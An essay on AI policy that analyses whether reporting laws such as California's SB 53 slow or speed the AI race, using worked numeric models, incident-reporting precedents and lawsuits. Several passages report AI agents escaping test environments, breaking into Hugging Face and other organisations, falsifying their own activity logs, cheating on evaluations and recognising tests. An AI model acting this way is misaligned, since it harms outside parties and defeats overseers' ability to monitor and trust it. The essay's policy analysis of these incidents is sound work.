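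The model leaves out how much a developer invests, and this omission favours the defenders of modest rules. Suppose the prize grows with the square root of spending, so that doubling the spending x raises the prize by about 41%. The developer then chooses x to maximize

(1 − q)k√x − x,

where k is a constant, and the best choice is x = (1 − q)²k²/4. Lowering q from 0.10 to 0.05 now raises spending by 11%, and lowering it from 0.45 to 0.35 raises it by 40%. So even a small reassurance can add to the race when nobody expects a ban. In practice a developer can increase its spending only if it can find the chips, electricity and staff.

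The model also omits factors that make developers less sensitive to approval than it implies. One is that developers sign contracts in advance. If a developer already owes 400 of the 600 whatever happens, finishing costs only another 200, and it will carry on unless q exceeds 0.80. Anthropic's minimum payments work this way. The threat of a halt should therefore influence a developer most before it commits to the next round of data centres.

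Rivals matter too, because a developer that stays out may lose the business it has. Suppose it would lose customers worth 300 to competitors unless a halt stopped everyone. It then invests if

(1 − q)(1,000 + 300) > 600,

which holds for any q below about 0.54. The cut from 0.45 to 0.35 no longer changes the decision, because fear of rivals was already enough to make the developer build.

The calculation would change if only one company faced the halt. If the Fable 5 order had lasted, some of Anthropic's customers would presumably have moved to OpenAI or Google, giving them more money to race with. A halt that binds every company removes that problem. In June Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)).

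In the model, a stop is also total and permanent, whereas the Fable 5 order lasted 18 days. Governments will probably use short suspensions far more often than bans. A developer would see a suspension as a disruption to manage, and a good relationship with the regulator could reduce that disruption without affecting whether the developer builds.

### Why a company might fight a rule that protects it

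The industry's heavy spending against state AI rules counts against the view that those rules protect it. The model suggests why a company might oppose them. To a developer that will build anyway, lowering q from 0.10 to 0.05 is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. It should oppose a rule with that effect if the rule costs more than 50, including the risk that it leads to a stricter one. It should also oppose a rule that it expects to raise q, for instance because incident reports will alarm legislators. Companies could be wrong about how a rule will affect q, but they have a strong financial incentive to judge it correctly.

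The reply is that "the industry" doesn't have a single interest. A venture capital firm with stakes in hundreds of start-ups gains little from making frontier models look safe, since nobody is proposing to ban most of what those start-ups sell. Anthropic has more to gain because it recruits and sells partly on its reputation for care. OpenAI's position seems to have changed with its circumstances. It asked for a stronger SB 53 only after the Hugging Face break-in, when people had much more reason to want the company stopped. This is consistent with a company valuing approval most when it might lose it, but OpenAI may also have changed its mind because of the incident.

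A company can also oppose a bill and then use the law, as Meta may have been doing when it welcomed SB 53. Once a law passes, the company has to pay to comply anyway, so it may as well tell legislators and customers that it does. Its earlier opposition is good evidence that it didn't think the protection was worth the cost of complying, but much weaker evidence that the protection is worth nothing.

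## What reporting rules tell governments, and whether it helps later action

Many defenders of reporting rules are counting on incident reports to alarm legislators, which some developers have reason to fear. They argue that a government can't write a good licence requirement or speed limit without knowing what the models can do, and that the companies have most of that knowledge. If they are right, a modest rule makes a later restriction more likely and better designed, which is the opposite of what the charge predicts. The first serious test of this argument was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when SB 53's reporting duty performed badly.

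### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) first outlined the approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around this idea from Newsom's expert group, according to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

In the Carnegie Endowment's implementation study, Ziosi and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management because they have much of the relevant expertise. In return, developers disclose the evidence behind their practices, and government bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better laws.

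SB 53 is weakest at verifying compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to do this, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues view the law more favorably, but they think California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They aren't disinterested, since three of them, Scott Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped write the 2025 report, and Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

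### What a report is worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance that frontier models are dangerous enough to need a strict measure, such as a licence. The measure gains 100 if it is needed and loses 40 if it isn't. A legislature that adopts it without further evidence can expect

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2,

which is barely better than doing nothing.

Now suppose the legislature passes a reporting law first and adopts the strict measure only if a report reveals the danger. If reports reveal half of the dangerous cases and never raise a false alarm, the expected value is

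0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15.

If they reveal only a tenth of the dangerous cases, it is

0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3.

| Share of dangerous cases that reports reveal | Chance of danger when no report arrives | Value of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2 |
| A tenth | 28% | 3 |
| Half | 18% | 15 |
| All | 0% | 30 |

The value of reporting rules therefore depends almost entirely on which events developers have to report. If reports reveal less than a fifteenth of the dangerous cases, they add nothing, because a legislature that receives no report learns too little to change what it should do. But a lower reporting threshold will probably also bring in more false alarms. If reports that reveal half of the dangerous cases also wrongly suggested danger in a fifth of the harmless ones, their value would fall from 15 to 9.4.

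The example also shows why people who want a halt are often unimpressed by this reply. If a needed measure gains 200 instead of 100, the legislature should adopt it even when no report arrives, since

0.15 × 200 − 0.7 × 40 = 2,

and that is still better than waiting. Reports that reveal half of the dangerous cases can't change this legislature's decision, so they have no value to it. Someone who sees the stakes this way might still want the reports, but only to persuade other people.

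Reports can raise or lower the chance of restriction, depending on what the legislature would have done without them. If it would have imposed restrictions anyway, the chance falls from 100% to 15%, for good reasons and without anyone mistaking reporting for safety. If it would have waited for evidence, the chance rises from zero to 15%. California looks more like a state that would have waited, because Newsom rejected SB 1047 when the state had no reporting law to rely on.

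A legislator could also read too much into a year in which no report reveals a danger. If reports reveal only a tenth of dangerous cases, such a year lowers a 30% chance of danger only to 28%. A legislator who assumes that the reporting system works might take it as proof that the models are safe, which would be a version of the certification effect.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

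In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion, and had announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly committee hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

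California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the legal question has the same answer in all three states. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition to the case. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from an injury to a mass-casualty or billion-dollar event. The break-in was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it didn't fit the loss-of-control category because nobody was hurt. Legislators had narrowed several categories to harmful events while SB 53 was in the Assembly, and a broader version might have covered the break-in.

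The remaining category covers deception by a model, and it has three elements that must all be present.

| Element | Reason to think the event met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The models got around OpenAI's restrictions | They may only have used every means they had to finish the task |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking ability and did not plan for an attack on a real company | The event began during a safety test |
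| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | The models attacked an outside company without instructions to do so | The damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |

Arnold and Llerena thought the first element was uncertain because, in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence for deception became stronger in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, the groups found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

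Commentators disagree about the second element. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only tests meant to provoke the deception itself. Their reading fits the wording better because the statute refers to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior".

They consider the third element the hardest to satisfy, and it probably decides the case. The models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, both of which the definition of catastrophic risk mentions. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident, and a developer can nearly always argue that a small break-in doesn't demonstrate such a risk.

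New York's and Illinois's laws weren't in force in July. If they had been, the shared definition would have led to the same dispute, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

Officials would have learned little even from a mandatory report. Under the statutory text, which CounselStack reproduces, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen warning signs. They also object to the logic of the definition, because officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, until they have the details that a report is supposed to provide.

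OpenAI gave the public more than SB 53 would have required, but it decided what to disclose and on what terms. It limited the outside investigators to an 18-day period from 26 June, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

### Whether European law required one

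The EU's AI Act sets a vaguer threshold. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, with no minimum sum and no required link to a possible catastrophe. The Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report doesn't amount to admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

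OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal scholars Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that it had to, though they warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) disagrees that OpenAI had to report the July incident. One likely difficulty is that at least one of the models involved was unreleased, while the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market.

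Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed OpenAI filed no formal report about a second event, the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Europe's larger advantage is probably that its regulator can ask further questions. In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, says the AI Office acted because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must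 remain under human direction’*, notes that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these events. But SB 53's reporting section gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such power to demand details. The state's attorney general sought them instead, subpoenaing OpenAI and later suing it.

Some of what the European Commission learns could reach American officials. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that sign an agreement to protect it. If the United States signed one, the Commission could tell US officials about an accident at a Californian company.

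### What California has received so far

Nobody outside the state government seems to know how many incident reports California has received. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services has not published a count. Its first annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, will give the legislature and the governor anonymized, combined information. New York and Illinois have nothing to publish yet.

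The document may be short. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or an earlier incident in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

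By November the governor's office was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Many may have been minor, but if SB 53 required reports on few or none of them, the law is closer to the one-tenth case in the worked example than to the one-half case.

The state has other sources of information. Developers' quarterly summaries of their internal-use assessments could contain more than the incident reports. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have told the state what happened to it. The Office of Emergency Services has to review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

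### What legislators did with the news

The political response was much stronger than the reporting system. In late August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In early September the legislators behind the three state laws asked the companies for a pact, which they called a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, and said it was no replacement for government action, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Newsom ordered new safety recommendations later that month.

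On 27 October Bauer-Kahan's committee held an oversight hearing on what SB 53 had achieved, and asked company executives about cases in which they had lost control of AI agents. She promised a comprehensive package of bills once the legislature returned. "It isn't acceptable just to allow these models to be put into the wild," she said (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

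The recommendations that California Governor Newsom's office published on 18 November would turn the state's incremental regime into a restrictive one. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom also proposed wider incident reporting and cited the escapes as a reason to act. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

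California senators introduced the first bills on 7 December. The package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). The Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). These are only proposals, and SB 53's definition of a reportable incident remains in effect.

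This sequence is good evidence that information about dangerous behaviour can make restriction more likely, but it does little to show that reporting laws supply that information. Hugging Face announced the break-in because it was the victim, OpenAI then explained it voluntarily, and journalists uncovered the German case. All of this could have happened without SB 53.

SB 53 may have helped indirectly. Because of it, a committee could hold a hearing on the law's results, an official had to explain in public why the state had no right to a report, and reporters had a simple story about a gap that needed closing. Without the law, legislators might have spent the autumn debating whether to require reports at all.

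One episode fits the charge better. When Mission Local asked whether Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047, his spokeswoman replied that the question ignored SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto. His office was using a modest law to answer people who wanted a stricter one. It didn't rely on that answer for long, since Newsom ordered the new recommendations nine days after the article appeared.

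The strongest complaint about the lost time concerns the veto of SB 1047. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the break-in, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. SB 53 can't have caused that delay, since it came after the veto.

### What factories and pilots report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that proposals for AI incident reporting often have conflicting aims. A system that exposes bad companies will probably look different from one that helps an industry learn from its mistakes, and the United States has long experience with both kinds.

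Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster. It requires factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical to report how much they release each year, but it doesn't require them to release less. The government publishes the figures for each plant by name, so residents, journalists and investors can compare companies.

The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the original chemicals from manufacturing plants fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

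The inventory also helped pass the strict Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, because supporters could now cite an official total of 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air emissions a year. This is probably the best precedent for the claim that disclosure leads to restriction, but it isn't conclusive. Congress had been unhappy with the old rules on toxic air pollution for years, and President Bush also wanted a new law.

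The reported decline is hard to interpret. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new formula can lower the reported figure even if emissions stay the same. De Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always match the change in the readings. Other environmental rules were becoming stricter in the same years. Nobody can check whether emissions were already falling, because no comparable figures exist from before the inventory.

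In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report such near misses in confidence. NASA runs the system because NASA has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system has received more than two million reports, and its staff issue warnings about hazards the reports reveal.

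Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, navigation equipment and training all improved in the same period, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the reports. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and a rise may only mean that more pilots are filing them.

Information also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then looked at data the FAA already had and found 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

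| | Toxics Release Inventory | Aviation reporting system | SB 53 incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Handling enough of a listed chemical | Anything a pilot or other worker thinks unsafe | Usually death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| Who can read it | Anyone | NASA staff, who publish it without names | State officials, and others they choose to share it with |
| Why people report accurately | Fines, though checks are limited | Confidentiality and protection from most penalties | Fines, for large developers only |
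| Main weakness | Plants estimate their own figures | Nobody knows how many events go unreported | Near misses mostly fall outside it |

SB 53's incident reports lack the main strength of either system, because the public can't use them to shame a careless developer and the state can't use them to learn from most near misses. Arnold and Llerena's proposals would move the law closer to the aviation model. Companies would have to report events that are surprising, reveal an advanced capability in a dangerous field or expose a security failure, even if nobody has been harmed. They could combine and anonymize routine reports, and officials would have the power to investigate and to revise the rules as the risks change.

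### When models recognize the test

SB 53 also relies on evaluations that developers summarize in public, which can in principle reveal a danger before any incident. For example, a test showing that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon would give legislators a reason to act.

Developers choose their own tests, though. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must disclose only the risks they assess, and no rule says how thorough an assessment must be, they have a reason to assess risks badly or not at all.

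The models' own behavior is making test results less reliable. METR has reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were apparently looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Such cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which can cause a false alarm. If a model recognizes a test and behaves better than usual, the test could miss a danger altogether.

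The evidence on this worsened in late 2026. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without reasoning that a monitor can read, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models.

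In the worked example, suppose that tests would reveal half of the dangerous cases, but that dangerous models recognize half of the tests and behave well in them. The tests then reveal only a quarter of the dangerous cases, and their value falls from 15 to

0.3 × 0.25 × 100 = 7.5.

The chance of danger after a clean result is now 24% instead of 18%, although the published summary would look the same. The difference matters most for tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it would sabotage safety research. Tests of what a model can do are harder for the model to distort, because it would have to underperform deliberately.

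Unplanned incidents are therefore becoming more valuable as evidence. A model that escapes while its developer is measuring something else may show officials how it behaves when it isn't adjusting its behavior to pass a safety test. The definitions that California, New York and Illinois share would let a developer leave most such escapes unreported.

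## Whether modest rules raise the cost of racing

Defenders of modest rules also argue that complying takes developers time and money, and that a company may race less if racing is more expensive. But compliance costs give a company a reason to slow down only if they rise when it moves faster.

### Four costs

| Cost | Does it rise with speed? | Size under SB 53 for a company like Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
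| Paperwork and staff | Slightly, since each new model needs a report | Small |
| Delay before release | Yes | None, unless the company's own framework requires a delay |
| Fines | Only if hurrying leads to violations | At most $1 million per violation |
| Lawsuits | Yes, if hurrying causes harm | No fixed limit |

Suppose each model release costs a developer $500 million, and the first release of the year would earn $2 billion, the second $1.2 billion, the third $600 million and the fourth $200 million. The developer will release three models. A compliance department that costs $50 million a year would not change that number, because the third release would still earn $100 million more than it costs. A charge of $150 million per release would cut the number to two.

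More generally, if n releases bring in R(n) and each costs c, the developer adds another whenever

R(n + 1) − R(n) > c.

The fixed cost doesn't appear. It could drive a company out of business, but one with billions in revenue won't close because of a compliance department.

SB 53 adds a little to the cost of racing, because large developers must publish a report on each new model. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the report can be part of a system card, which the leading developers were already publishing.

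Delaying a model could cost a developer much more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to about $1.3 billion a week. If postponing a model by a week cost the company 5% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $65 million. But SB 53 sets no waiting period, so any delay has to come from the developer's own framework.

SB 53 may have slowed OpenAI's work in August 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capability, and it paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. SB 53 legally required the pause if OpenAI's framework called for those controls. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so the company had other good reasons to pause.

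### What compliance is likely to cost

No official body seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as setting up a public computing cluster.

The nearest official Californian figure is for a different set of rules, on risk assessments under the state's privacy law. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* explains how the state's economists arrived at it. After talking to people in the industry, they assumed that each business would need 120 hours in the first year. They priced an hour at $56.40, a blend of wages for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. That gives

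120 × $56.40 = $6,768

per business. They then multiplied by the number of businesses that might be covered, which gave totals of $89 million to about $354 million. The official estimate of $207 million is the average of the low, medium and high scenarios, a method that the same article, cross-posted on LessWrong, criticizes.

In 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimate covers products such as hiring software and predates the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

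A frontier safety framework takes more work than a privacy assessment. If it takes a thousand times as many hours, or about 60 people working full time, it would cost $30 million a year at $250 an hour. Anthropic takes in that much in about four hours. The true cost could be several times higher or lower, but either way the paperwork won't slow a large developer down.

### Eight minutes of revenue

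The fines are smaller still. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic takes in about $128,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is worth

$1,000,000 / $128,000 ≈ 8 minutes

of revenue. California would have to prove about 185 violations, and get the maximum for each, to take a single day's revenue. The European maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is about eleven days' revenue for a company of any size, which a finance department would notice.

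A fine can still hurt a company more than its amount suggests, because customers, investors and other plaintiffs would learn from the finding behind it that the company had broken its word on safety. If the company relies on a reputation for care to recruit staff, that could matter more than the money.

### Suing a company over its own promises

The best argument that modest rules raise the cost of racing is that they can help people sue developers. Damages have no fixed limit, and rushed testing makes harm more likely. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) points out, but anyone can read a published framework, and a plaintiff in any state can compare it with what the company did.

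California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on comparing OpenAI's conduct with its own policies. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", says it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages.

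Bonta brings his claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so he could probably have sued without SB 53. Those laws also offer stronger remedies. According to a summary in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from unfair competition, fix the practices that created the nuisance, and pay $2,500 for each violation. Such penalties can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties against Johnson & Johnson of $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations in its misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was about $302 million, which is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue.

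A court order about how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the penalties. According to CyberScoop, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If a judge required more human monitoring, every experiment would become slower and more expensive. However, Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubts that the suit will move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction.

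Other plaintiffs have used a company's own statements against it. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their own laws, mainly for claiming without foundation that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing. Iowa brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. None of the eight has a frontier AI law like California's, so a developer can face this kind of suit wherever it has customers. Vinyas notes that some of the states have asked courts to stop the development or evaluation of new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

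The suit by Public Citizen and other nonprofits shows how a legally required disclosure can have the same effect. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the warning about insurers from Anthropic's amended share-offering document, which the company had filed two days earlier.

These cases give developers a reason to promise and say less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish something, which is probably its main contribution to legal exposure, but it still allows vague wording. According to the committee's analysis, the act's ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

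### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which include misleading customers. Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that on 14 October 2026 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and privacy policies. Its lawyers could use these to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer.

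The agency also planned to make senior executives testify. Later in October, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's senior executives, and that the company said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Design changes would affect the race more than legal costs.

The FTC has not accused either company of violating a safety framework, and such a case might be hard to win. The agency would normally have to show that a false statement was likely to affect customers' decisions. Few people read a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot, though a bank buying access for its staff might read one.

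Online privacy law is a good precedent. Since 2004, California has required websites that collect residents' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. Like SB 53, that law lets companies decide most of what their policies say. The FTC treats privacy promises as enforceable. It accused Facebook of breaking several, put the company under an order in 2012, and in 2019 got it to pay $5 billion for violating the order. That was about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year, and far more than a company could be fined under SB 53.

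But Facebook kept growing, and many companies wrote privacy policies broad enough to permit almost anything they wanted to do with people's data. In a 2014 Pew survey, 52% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all their information confidential. Privacy policies therefore created both legal risk for companies and false confidence among users, and safety frameworks could easily do the same.

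### When a common floor stops companies from cutting corners

Bores's argument for minimum standards could hold even if they cost the industry very little. In his example, Company A tests a model for six months, while Company B tests for three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it cuts its next round of testing to three months. Then both companies cut to two months, and then to one. If a law made both test for six months, neither would gain by cutting.

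To see when this works, suppose the market for a new model is worth 100, which the companies split equally if they launch together. A three-month lead moves 15 from the slower company to the faster one. An extra three months of testing is worth 8 to the company that does it, because its product has fewer faults. Each cell gives A's result first and then B's.

| | B tests for six months | B tests for three months |
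|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | 58, 58 | 43, 65 |
| A tests for three months | 65, 43 | 50, 50 |

Each company gains 7 by testing for three months instead of six, whatever its rival does. Both therefore test for three months and end up with 50 each. A law requiring at least six months of testing would leave each with 58, so on these numbers a careful company should support it out of self-interest.

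The minimum works only if breaking it costs more than 7% of the market. For a $10 billion market, the penalty has to be more than $700 million. A $1 million fine would be enough only if the market were worth less than about $14 million.

Liability could make up the difference. Suppose that launching three months early adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage. Suppose also that the victims would win 30% of the time without a published framework and 50% of the time with one. The framework then raises the expected cost of hurrying from

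0.02 × 0.3 × $20 billion = $120 million

to

0.02 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $200 million.

The extra $80 million is far more than any fine under SB 53, but the company still gains by hurrying. If the accident would do $100 billion in damage, the expected cost rises from $600 million to $1 billion, and the framework changes the decision. These figures are invented, but they suggest that published promises slow a company only when it already has a lot to lose in court. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so liability deters large accidents better than the very worst ones.

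SB 53 has a more basic problem as a common minimum standard, because it holds each company to its own framework. If company A has promised six months of testing and company B has promised three, the law holds each to its own promise. A is then at a legal disadvantage as well as a commercial one, and its easiest remedy is to rewrite its framework to promise less testing. Letting companies write their own standards can therefore recreate the race that Bores wants to stop.

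New York's cybersecurity law, which Bores offers as a model, requires companies to take reasonable security measures, and the attorney general can sue those that don't. A court can apply that standard to every company, regardless of the company's own policy. The original RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases was similar. Bores also points out that Wall Street stayed in New York after the state regulated financial firms' cybersecurity, so a binding minimum standard need not drive an industry away.

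Companies can still race under a strict testing minimum. If both companies test for six months, a one-month lead is still worth 5% of the market, or $500 million if the market is worth $10 billion. Each company would pay up to that amount for extra chips that let it finish training a month sooner. If both buy them, neither gains a lead, and both models arrive a month earlier. The minimum improves testing but doesn't keep the race from speeding up. To prevent that, a law would have to limit the pace itself, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would.

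The regulatory floor must also cover every serious rival. SB 53's full duties don't apply to a developer with less than $500 million in revenue, and California has little practical power over a Chinese company that only offers its model for download. If such a company is a few months behind, American developers could lose much of their lead to a three-month testing requirement, and they would press legislators to relax it.

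Companies could try to agree on a minimum standard, but they may need a law to do so without risking antitrust liability. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports on a suit claiming that the four companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Obeying a statute that binds everyone isn't an agreement between competitors, so a legislated minimum would avoid much of that risk.

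### Whether the costs protect large companies

Another objection is that compliance costs help the largest developers by burdening smaller ones. OpenAI made this argument in its 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez). The argument is true of fixed costs in general. The $30 million compliance bill imagined above would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its current rate, but 6% of revenue for a company that took in $500 million.

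The laws largely avoid this by exempting smaller companies from their main duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research. The revenue test counts a company's affiliates, so a large firm can't qualify for the exemption by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

Almost no small company would reach the computing threshold anyway. At $2 per chip-hour, running ten thousand chips for the 2,800 hours or so that it takes to pass it costs

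10,000 × 2,800 × $2 = $56 million,

and more in practice, because chips never run at full speed for months. For a start-up below the revenue line, buying enough chips will be a much bigger obstacle than the law.

Companies just above the revenue line have the best complaint, because they take on the full duties all at once. A gradual scale would be fairer to them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so the legislature will have a regular chance to adjust the line.

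If modest rules did drive out smaller developers, that would weaken the charge that such rules encourage racing. Fewer companies would be left in the race, and the leaders might feel less pressure to cut their testing. They might also earn more and spend it on larger training runs. But three or four of the largest developers already race hard against one another, and none of them is small enough for SB 53's paperwork to drive it out.
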